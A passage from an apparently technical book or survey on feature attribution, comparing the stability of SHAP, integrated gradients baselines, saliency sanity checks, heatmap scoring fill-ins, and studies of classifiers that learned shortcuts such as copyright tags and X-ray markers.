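
Yuan and colleagues also ranked features by the sum of their absolute attributions over all patients. They divided each ranking into quarters and used the Jaccard index to check whether corresponding quarters contained the same features.

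| Background rows | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The most and least important features were easier to identify than those in the middle. The exact order was less stable. A stricter score counts how many neighbouring features stay next to each other in the same order, with 1 meaning identical rankings. It averaged 0.43 with 100 background rows and 0.64 with 1,000. Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many background rows as the computing budget allows. Their results come from one hospital dataset and one neural network.

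Running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to run Kernel SHAP once on the 9,000 people in Give Me Some Credit, or roughly ten seconds per person. With 1,600 rows, it would take about two and a half minutes per person. That would be slow for a whole dataset, but probably fast enough for a lender to use when one refused applicant asks for an explanation.

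### Why averages over many people are steadier

Rankings for a whole dataset can be stable even when they are based on few cases. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value over 50, 100 or 300 cases, and compared these rankings with reference rankings based on up to 600 cases. They used random forests on seven datasets covering topics such as house prices and air quality. With 50 cases, the top five features overlapped with those in the reference rankings by 92% to 100% on average, and the rank correlations were between 0.96 and 1.00.

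The researchers averaged the explanations of these 50 cases, which were not background rows, so the result does not contradict the instability with 100 background rows. None of the seven datasets was about credit, and two had no more than five features, so the top five in those two had to overlap completely.

Errors in individual explanations can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 for each unit of a feature whose average is 50. SHAP then attributes −10 to the feature for a person with a value of 40, and +10 for a person with a value of 60. If the background sample has an average of 52, the attributions become −12 and +8. Both are wrong by 2, but their average size is still 10. The errors would not cancel if everyone in the group had a value of 40. Refused applicants may similarly fall mostly on one side of the average, so a feature ranking for them alone may be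 less stable than one for all applicants.

A stable overall ranking also hides differences between applicants. Even if a bank were certain that income is the most important feature across its applicants, savings could still be the main reason for one person's refusal.

A high rank also does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. The φ-table that Kim and colleagues propose therefore adds a second step, which uses the features with the highest SHAP ranks to fit a linear model to the black-box model's outputs. The table reports each coefficient with a confidence interval, how well the linear model fits, and how much the coefficients change when the cases are resampled.

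In the example on Californian house prices, average household occupancy ranked second. Its coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07, so its effect had no clear overall direction. This can happen when a feature raises the output at both high and low values, or when its effect depends on other features.

### Reporting the spread

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, propose replacing a single attribution with a distribution. Their program draws a random sample of the data with replacement, trains a new model on it, and computes SHAP values for the cases left out of the sample. It repeats this many times and adds up the absolute attributions for each feature in each run. The score for a feature is then:

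RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) · m² / s

P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals, and s is the standard deviation. Among features whose totals are never zero, one with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 24. The steadier feature ranks higher although its typical attribution is smaller.

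Xiang and colleagues tested the score on 600 simulated cases with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information about the outcome. With 1,000 runs, eight of the ten ranked among the top 12. An ordinary SHAP ranking from a single model put four of the ten in the first four places, but it gave the strongest of the ten a score of zero and ranked it 669th.

Ten runs also put eight informative features in the top 12, with about a hundredth of the computation. Xiang and colleagues justify using so few runs with a version of the central limit theorem. A feature's total is a sum over many cases, so it should roughly follow a normal distribution, and a few runs are enough to estimate that distribution's centre and spread. This requires that no small group of cases dominates the sum. The condition failed for a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, where they used 500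 runs and estimated the shape of the distribution directly.

The theorem also assumes that the attributions for different cases vary independently, which is doubtful because all the attributions in a run come from the same newly trained model.

RoSHAP's spread covers too much for a refused applicant, because it includes differences between models that the lender might have trained, while the applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision. The table for applicant 187 is closer to what the applicant needs, because the model stayed the same in all five runs. Hwang and colleagues recommend this kind of report, with the range of attributions and ranks for each feature. At about ten seconds per run, five runs for one applicant to a lender like the one in Give Me Some Credit would take less than a minute.

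## Integrated gradients on a photograph

SHAP's explanations for applicant 187 differed partly because the program drew its background rows at random. Integrated gradients, in its usual form, draws nothing at random, so every run on the same photograph gives the same heatmap. But the whole heatmap depends on one alternative, usually a black image.

### From gradients to integrated gradients

A neural network receives a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph as a list of 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of the network's output for one class, such as "goldfinch", with respect to each number. A large gradient means that a slight change to that number would change the output a lot.

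The gradient can be small even for pixels that matter, as in the earlier example of a function that rises and then stays flat. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots a network's output for the correct class as a photograph brightens from black to its normal appearance. The output rises early and then levels off.

Integrated gradients covers the whole range from the baseline to the photograph:

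IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the photograph and x′ᵢ is its brightness in the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the method multiplies it by the difference in brightness, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black baseline for photographs because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is near zero. They note that an image of random noise contains no objects either, but expect black to give cleaner pictures of edges. In their example from a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the heatmap highlighted a few spots on the retina that matched visible lesions.

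### A photograph with two pixels

Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a model recognises killer whales by a white patch next to black skin. Its output for two pixels a and b is a × (1 − b). In the photograph, a = 1 and b = 0, so the output is 1. Both pixels matter, because the output would fall to 0 if a turned black or b turned white.

With a black baseline, the images along the line are (α, 0). The white pixel's gradient is 1 everywhere on the line, and the pixel differs from the baseline by 1, so its attribution is 1. The black pixel's gradient averages −½, so the model's output does depend on it. But the pixel's difference from the baseline is 0, so its attribution is 0. With a black baseline, this is true of any black pixel in any model, however large its gradient.

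| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Attribution of the white pixel | Attribution of the black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Reversed (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over uniform random baselines | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In every row, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline. The black baseline passes this check exactly, even though its heatmap leaves out half of what the model uses.

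Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the zero attribution is intended, since a pixel that matches the baseline counts as missing and should get no credit. That makes sense if black means nothing is there, but a killer whale's skin is black. In their medical example, the baseline for blood sugar is zero, so a patient's blood sugar of zero gets an attribution of zero, although that level would be fatal.

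The straight path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

### White, blurred and random baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients to real photographs using Inception V4, a network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With a black baseline, the heatmap for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. A white baseline would leave out white objects in the same way, and a baseline of any other single colour would leave out objects of that colour.

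They tried several other baselines to avoid this. A reversed baseline sets every pixel as far as possible from its value in the photograph, so no pixel matches, but it contains so much information about the photograph that it hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy looks more like missing information to a person, but blurring barely changes smooth areas, so pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit and edges get more. Random noise favours no colour, but some pixels match it by chance and get little credit. Averaging the results over many noise images gives these pixels credit too.

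To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the output fell. Random noise and baselines from the training data did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred, which suggests that a heatmap scores better when its baseline represents missing pixels the same way the test does. When they instead replaced a box around the centre of each heatmap, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random heatmap, probably because the objects were in the middle of most photographs. They did not name a best baseline.

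### Baselines drawn from data

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines from the training data:

EGᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

For each draw, the program picks a random training image x′ and one random point α on the line from that image to the photograph. A black pixel now gets credit if the model responds to it and some training images are brighter there. If every training image is black there, as in the corners of many scans, the pixel still gets no credit, because the difference between the photograph and x′ is zero in every draw.

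On synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark scores. Most of the margins were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67, and the data were not photographs.

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) argue that integrated gradients tend to undervalue dark pixels when the baseline is black, and that expected gradients tend to overvalue the background when the baselines are random training images. They show this on selected photographs and do not count how often it happens.

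They also give an example in which any distant baseline causes trouble. A model outputs x₁ + 3x₂ when both values are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The second rule applies at (1.5, 1.5) and at (4, 4), so x₁ matters three times as much as x₂ at both points. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) attributes 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂ at the first point, and 10 and 6 at the second. x₂ ranks higher at (1.5, 1.5) because most of the line from (0, 0) runs through the region where the first rule applies. Yang and colleagues call this misleading. The attributions correctly divide the rise in output from (0, 0), but they do not describe the rule that applies at the point being explained.

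Local path integration therefore takes its baselines from images whose network outputs are similar to the photograph's. It runs the training images through the network and groups them by output, with nine groups for the network VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. It then draws baselines only from the photograph's group.

Yang and colleagues scored the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion score is the average share of the output that remains as the program removes pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average share as the program adds pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

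| Method | Baselines × points on each line | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heatmap | – | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | – | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 × 20 | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 20 × 1 | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 20 × 1 | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

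Yang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms the others, but in the last column the plain gradient is clearly ahead, and integrated gradients does worse than a random heatmap. Their method's lead over expected gradients is tiny in both deletion columns.

Local baselines also change what the heatmap explains. If a killer whale's group consists mostly of other sea animals, the heatmap shows what distinguishes the whale from them. Water may then get little credit, even if the network relies on it to tell sea animals from birds.

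### Steps along a line and numbers of baselines

Integrated gradients with 20 steps and expected gradients with 20 baselines both need 20 gradient calculations, but the two numbers do different things.

Taking more steps makes the average along one line more accurate. In the two-pixel example with the mid-grey baseline, the exact value for each pixel is 0.375. Ten evenly spaced steps give 0.3875, and 50 give 0.3775. Sundararajan and colleagues usually take enough steps to keep the error within 5%. But with a black baseline, the black pixel gets zero after any number of steps.

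Averaging attributions over a black and a white baseline, rather than using the black one alone, changes the quantity being estimated. In the two-pixel example, the pixels' attributions change from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each. If the baselines are instead random draws from a fixed population, more draws reduce only the sampling error, as with SHAP's background rows.

Expected gradients averages over both the baselines and the points on the lines. Sturmfels and colleagues found that with 500 gradient calculations, its attributions added up to the right total less accurately than those of integrated gradients with 500 steps. They leave open whether including the baseline colour justifies this loss of accuracy.

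Computing attributions throughout a network's training, for example to discourage reliance on certain features, can take a lot of computation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, estimate that training with expected gradients and 32 baselines would take about 130 times as long as training with their method. For a single photograph, a few hundred gradient calculations are usually practical.

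### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same cannot help anyone find a fault in the network.

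Plain gradients changed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation hardly changed. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and its heatmaps look sharper. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation, hardly changed either. The heatmaps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a network.

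The outline of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients heatmap after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately. The outline remained because the formula multiplies the average gradients by (x − x′), which is the photograph itself when the baseline is black. Even if the average gradients are noise, the product is a speckled copy of the photograph. A person who judges the heatmap by eye could mistake this copy for evidence that the network relies on the bird.

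A second test used networks that had been trained on images with shuffled labels and had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label, although the label was arbitrary.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, a heatmap may highlight the digit for both a trained and an untrained network, and still be correct for the trained one. They therefore built tasks in which the relevant object was known. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In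 their examples, the heatmaps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of untrained networks.

This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. It does not help a developer whose photographs each show one centred object, because the heatmap may look the same whether or not the network works. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful heatmap must depend on the model, but they consider the test too weak for choosing between methods. Sturmfels and colleagues had already shown that the test can also mislead in the other direction. They hid the label in specks scattered over images of digits, and the heatmap of a network with over 99% accuracy looked like that of an untrained one.

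*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies this test to a newer kind of image network and reports that the heatmaps changed substantially when the weights were random. The method is therefore not just detecting edges, but its heatmaps could still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

### Covering segments of a photograph

Other methods need no gradients. They divide the photograph into segments, cover some of them and run the network on the result. The heatmap depends on how the method draws the segments, which combinations it covers and what it covers them with.

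Pihlgren and Främling varied the first two choices separately on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They divided each photograph into either a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 segments that follow the photograph's colours. They then either gave every pixel in a segment the same attribution or blended the attributions of neighbouring segments. The scores below are percentages on the same scale as their results for different sample sizes, and higher is better. RISE credits a segment with the network's average output when that segment is visible.

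| Segments | Attribution within a segment | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Same for every pixel | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Blended | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Following colours | Same for every pixel | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Following colours | Blended | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

The choice between LIME, SHAP and RISE changed the score by at most 1.2 points, while the segments and blending together changed it by about three points. A comparison that gives each method its own segments may therefore reflect differences in the segments more than differences in the methods.

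The combinations of covered segments mattered even more. With 50 randomly covered images, LIME scored 6.8% and RISE scored 16.0%. LIME has to estimate up to 49 segment coefficients and a constant, so 50 images leave almost no extra data for averaging out noise. Covering one segment at a time scored 13.3% with either method. It also misses duplicate evidence, such as when either ear is enough for a network to recognise a cat.

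Pihlgren and Främling always covered segments with the average colour of ImageNet, so their scores do not show how much the choice of fill-in matters. Covering part of a grey elephant with a similar grey would barely change the image, which is the same problem as comparing a black pixel with a black baseline.

### How the scores depend on the fill-in

The deletion and insertion scores also need a fill-in for the pixels they remove. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using fill-ins such as black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed substantially with the fill-in.

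They prove that this can happen even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.1 and a weight of 5, and another has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 1. Painting the first pixel black lowers the output by 0.5, and painting the second black lowers it by 0.9, so the second matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 raises the output by an average of 2.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first matters more. Integrated gradients therefore scores better when pixels are painted black, and the plain gradient scores better when noise is added.

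Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. The score therefore largely measures how the network handles such images. The researchers also found a trade-off among the usual fill-ins, since those that removed more information produced stranger images. The network often assigned a confident label to an image made entirely of fill-in.

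A generative model can fill in something more realistic, but this can hide what the network uses. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow, and the network's output will not fall. Picard and colleagues instead compute a separate "blank" image for each network, chosen so that the last layer receives a signal close to zero. These images gave a better trade-off than the other fill-ins, although the search may not find the best one for each network.

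These results weaken the comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Pihlgren and Främling, who each used an average colour as the fill-in. Pihlgren and Främling scored heatmaps by the difference between two removal orders, intending to make rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues tested this score with more methods and fill-ins and found that it did not make rankings fully consistent.

A score can also favour one type of attribution. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) distinguish attributions relative to a baseline from local ones, which describe the effect of small changes to the input. They tested seven methods on skin-lesion images and credit records. A common score, based on replacing features in order of importance, consistently favoured the baseline methods. In linear models, the gradient scored only slightly better than random numbers,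 even though it describes the effect of small changes exactly.

This happens because the common score counts an error whenever the program replaces a feature that has a positive attribution and the output doesn't fall. But a positive gradient only means that the output rises with the feature, so the output should rise if the replacement value is higher than the original. Iselborn and colleagues corrected for the direction of the change, which improved the scores of local methods, though less on the images than on the credit records.

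The main existing score for local methods avoids this error, but it has sampling error because it relies on random changes to the input. Iselborn and colleagues used 640 model runs per image to make that score reliable. They used 40 for their corrected score, which involves no random draws.

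## Heatmaps for horse photographs and chest X-rays

A heatmap explains a model's output for one image, but developers often look at a handful of heatmaps to judge what the model relies on in general. This sometimes works well. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised many horses by a copyright tag at the edge of the photograph. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

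### A copyright tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the edge patterns in eight areas of a photograph and feeds the summary to a linear model. The other was a neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

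The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If a unit's share, called its relevance, is 6 and it received inputs of 2 and 1 from two units below it, those units get 4 and 2. The method needs no baseline, and the pixels' relevances add up to the output itself.

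On one horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The tag was as common in the test photographs as in the training photographs, so the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on it did not show up in the test scores.

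Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edited pictures are alternatives chosen to test whether the classifier relied on the tag, and they extend the finding to images without a horse.

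The heatmap with the tag is a poor guide to the other four-fifths of the horse photographs, which have no tag. In some of these, the classifier relied on the wooden hurdles used in show jumping. A developer who checked five random horse photographs would have a 33% chance of seeing no tag. The chance falls to 11% with ten photographs and 1% with twenty. Missing the tag this way is also sampling error, but it comes from the choice of photographs to explain rather than the alternatives used to explain each one.

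Fewer heatmaps are enough when a model uses the same shortcut on nearly every image. The Fisher vector classifier almost always recognised boats by the water in the lower part of the picture. Boats below the horizon counted as evidence against "boat" because they hid some of the water.

### Grouping heatmaps by what they highlight

People first noticed the tag by looking through individual heatmaps. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already used relevance propagation to compare the two kinds of classifier and look for flaws in the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to search a whole dataset.

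SpRAy shrinks every heatmap for a class to a 20 × 20 grid, links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and then finds groups with many links inside them and few between them. The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the groups are completely separate, the matrix has one zero eigenvalue per group. Real groups usually overlap a little, so SpRAy counts the eigenvalues close to zero that come before a jump to larger values.

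The Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one the hurdles, one the tag in upright photographs and one the tag in wide photographs. The network's heatmaps formed a single group. The photographs also formed a single group, so sorting them by appearance would not have revealed the tag.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that people had missed when they inspected the heatmaps for all 20 classes. The neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers, partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the pictures. The network takes square inputs, so the program filled the gaps by repeating the border pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips in aeroplane photographs. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

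A person still has to look at each group and work out what its images have in common. The method also depends on where the highlighted pixels are, which is why the same tag produced two groups. A tag that appeared in a different place in every photograph would probably not form a group.

### Planted watermarks

The horse example does not tell us how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in an ordinary dataset. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, therefore built datasets in which they knew what a successful model had to use. (This is a different team from the one behind S-LIME.)

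They collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and assigned the labels at random, so the birds gave no information about the label. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colours. A model could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy on new photographs.

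An ideal heatmap for these models would put nearly all its attribution inside the altered area. None of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP came closest, putting an average of 69% of its attribution inside areas that covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would average 40%.

This measure is rather strict. Suppose a watermark covers 2% of the pixels, and each of its pixels has 20 times the attribution of a pixel elsewhere. The watermark's share of the attribution is only 40/(40 + 98), or 29%, but anyone looking at the heatmap would notice it. Low shares are more worrying for alterations such as blur, which are hard to see.

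The heatmaps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. If a model gives a negative label because the watermark is missing, the correct heatmap highlights the place where it would have been. LIME covers parts of the photograph, which can hide a watermark but is unlikely to create one. However many alternatives it draws for an unmarked photograph, none will contain the watermark, so the problem is the choice of reference.

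Zhou and colleagues also tested whether attributions fell when the model had less need of the alteration. They kept a share r of the original labels, so that a model using only the bird could be right at most that often. If a model is perfect with the watermark and guesses correctly half the time with no information, the watermark's Shapley value, measured in accuracy, is:

½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − a)]

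Here *a* is the accuracy from the bird alone. With *r* = 0.8, *a* is at most 0.8, so the watermark accounts for at least 0.35 of the total gain of 0.5, or 70%. With *r* = 0.6, it accounts for at least 90%. SHAP's attributions to the watermark fell clearly as *r* rose, as Shapley values should, but its attributions to the other alterations showed no clear fall.

A similar test on text used beer reviews in which only the articles revealed the label, with "the" in every positive review and "a" in every negative one. The models classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention weights, which developers sometimes display as a heatmap. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone nearly always selected the articles.

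Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any of these methods before using it on a real model. Developers would train a model that has to use a known feature, then check that the heatmap highlights that feature.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A trial run can only include shortcuts that someone has thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

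They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. A model counted as faulty if adding the planted signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class. It counted as sound if none of the signals did so for more than 10% of images.

The researchers measured heatmap similarity with an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays with a planted tag, where the ideal heatmap highlights only the tag.

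| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged X-rays, and the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound models, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound model on tagged X-rays, and the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row shows that the heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when the X-ray contained it. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the tag can therefore confirm this by making a heatmap for a tagged X-ray.

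An engineer who looks only at untagged X-rays has a harder task, because there is no tag for the heatmap to highlight. The similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 in the middle row mean that the two models' heatmaps looked different. But the engineer has only one model, and even two sound models might produce heatmaps that differ this much. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on this task and argues that some of them may be effective.

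The bottom row shows that heatmaps can raise false alarms. The sound model ignored the tag, yet its heatmaps were moderately similar to one that highlights only the tag. On the dog photographs, this similarity rose to between 0.73 and 0.81. Guided backpropagation had the highest figure in every row, probably because it can highlight a sharp-edged tag whether or not the model uses it, as an edge detector would.

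*Feature salience* (2026) tests this with a watermark on photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In one version of the training data, the watermark helped to tell the animals apart. In another, it appeared on half of the images regardless of the animal, and in a third it was absent. The paper concludes that a feature's salience, rather than its usefulness for the task, drives the explanations.

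All the methods in the 2022 tests performed poorly on the blurred background, even on images that contained it. A heatmap that marks an area cannot show whether the model responded to the area's sharpness or to the objects in it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on shortcuts.

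| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps helped somewhat, lowering the median rating by a point, but only to 3, which is neutral. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user specifies, so someone has to think of the shortcut before TCAV can test for it.

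### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Chest X-rays seem to offer a simpler test, since a radiologist can mark the abnormal area and compare it with the heatmap. Saporta, Gui and colleagues did this for seven heatmap methods and ten common conditions in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). All seven methods did consistently worse than radiologists, according to Ridley's news report *Solving the 'black box'*. The gap between GradCAM and the radiologists was largest for small or complex-shaped abnormalities. GradCAM also located abnormalities better when the model was more confident.

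A low score can result from a flawed heatmap or a flawed model. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from a letter in the corner of the X-ray. A correct heatmap highlights the letter and has no overlap with the radiologist's marking, but it is useful because it exposes the model's flaw. If another model uses the infected part of the lung and its heatmap wrongly highlights the letter, the overlap is also zero. A developer therefore can't tell from the score alone whether to fix the model or discard the heatmap.

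A high score is also ambiguous because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, agreement with human judgement makes an explanation plausible but does not show that it describes the model. The link with confidence does not resolve this ambiguity, since a model that has learned the real signs of a disease may be both more confident and easier to explain.

The result for small abnormalities is at least partly due to GradCAM's coarse heatmaps. A heatmap that highlights exactly the right cell could still help a doctor, but if each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and a nodule measures 10 × 10, the nodule fills only about 10% of the highlighted area.

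### COVID-19 models that relied on markers

Researchers can test whether the model is at fault by changing the suspicious part of the image and running the model again, as with the tag on the horse photographs. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) did this for models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

They copied the way other teams had built such models. The training data combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly taken from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single US institution, so the models could use any visible difference between the two sources as a sign of the disease. The models did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, and simpler models lost just as much.

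The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (the letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right), arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and one without COVID-19. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker typical of the others lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image, where it tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds.

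They also trained a generative network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The network changed the markers and the image borders, but it also increased or decreased the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The classifiers nearly always assigned the altered images to the new class. The network learns from the whole dataset what separates the two groups, so it can reveal differences that a heatmap for a single X-ray would not show.

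Here the heatmaps pointed to a real fault, and the swaps confirmed it. But the researchers already had reason to suspect a shortcut, because they knew the two groups of X-rays came from different places. The markers are also easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues found heatmaps most useful under these conditions.

Testing at another hospital does not solve the problem by itself. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both datasets. A model that used these clues could keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital without detecting the disease.

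Other shortcuts, such as sharpness or contrast, have no location for a heatmap to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether one such property is enough to separate the COVID-19 images from the rest. It was enough in the widely available COVIDx dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, but this approach examines the data directly and does not depend on which X-rays someone chooses to explain.

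Many developers still rely on reviewing selected heatmaps. *PulmoX-Net* presents a chest X-ray model with one representative heatmap for each of nine categories. It also reports that clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest and 9% showed attention to artefacts. At that rate, nine randomly chosen heatmaps would have a 43% chance of showing no attention to artefacts. The clinicians' review is much more informative than the nine examples, but it covered only X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so it cannot show whether artefacts caused the model's errors.

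### Clinicians and a biased model

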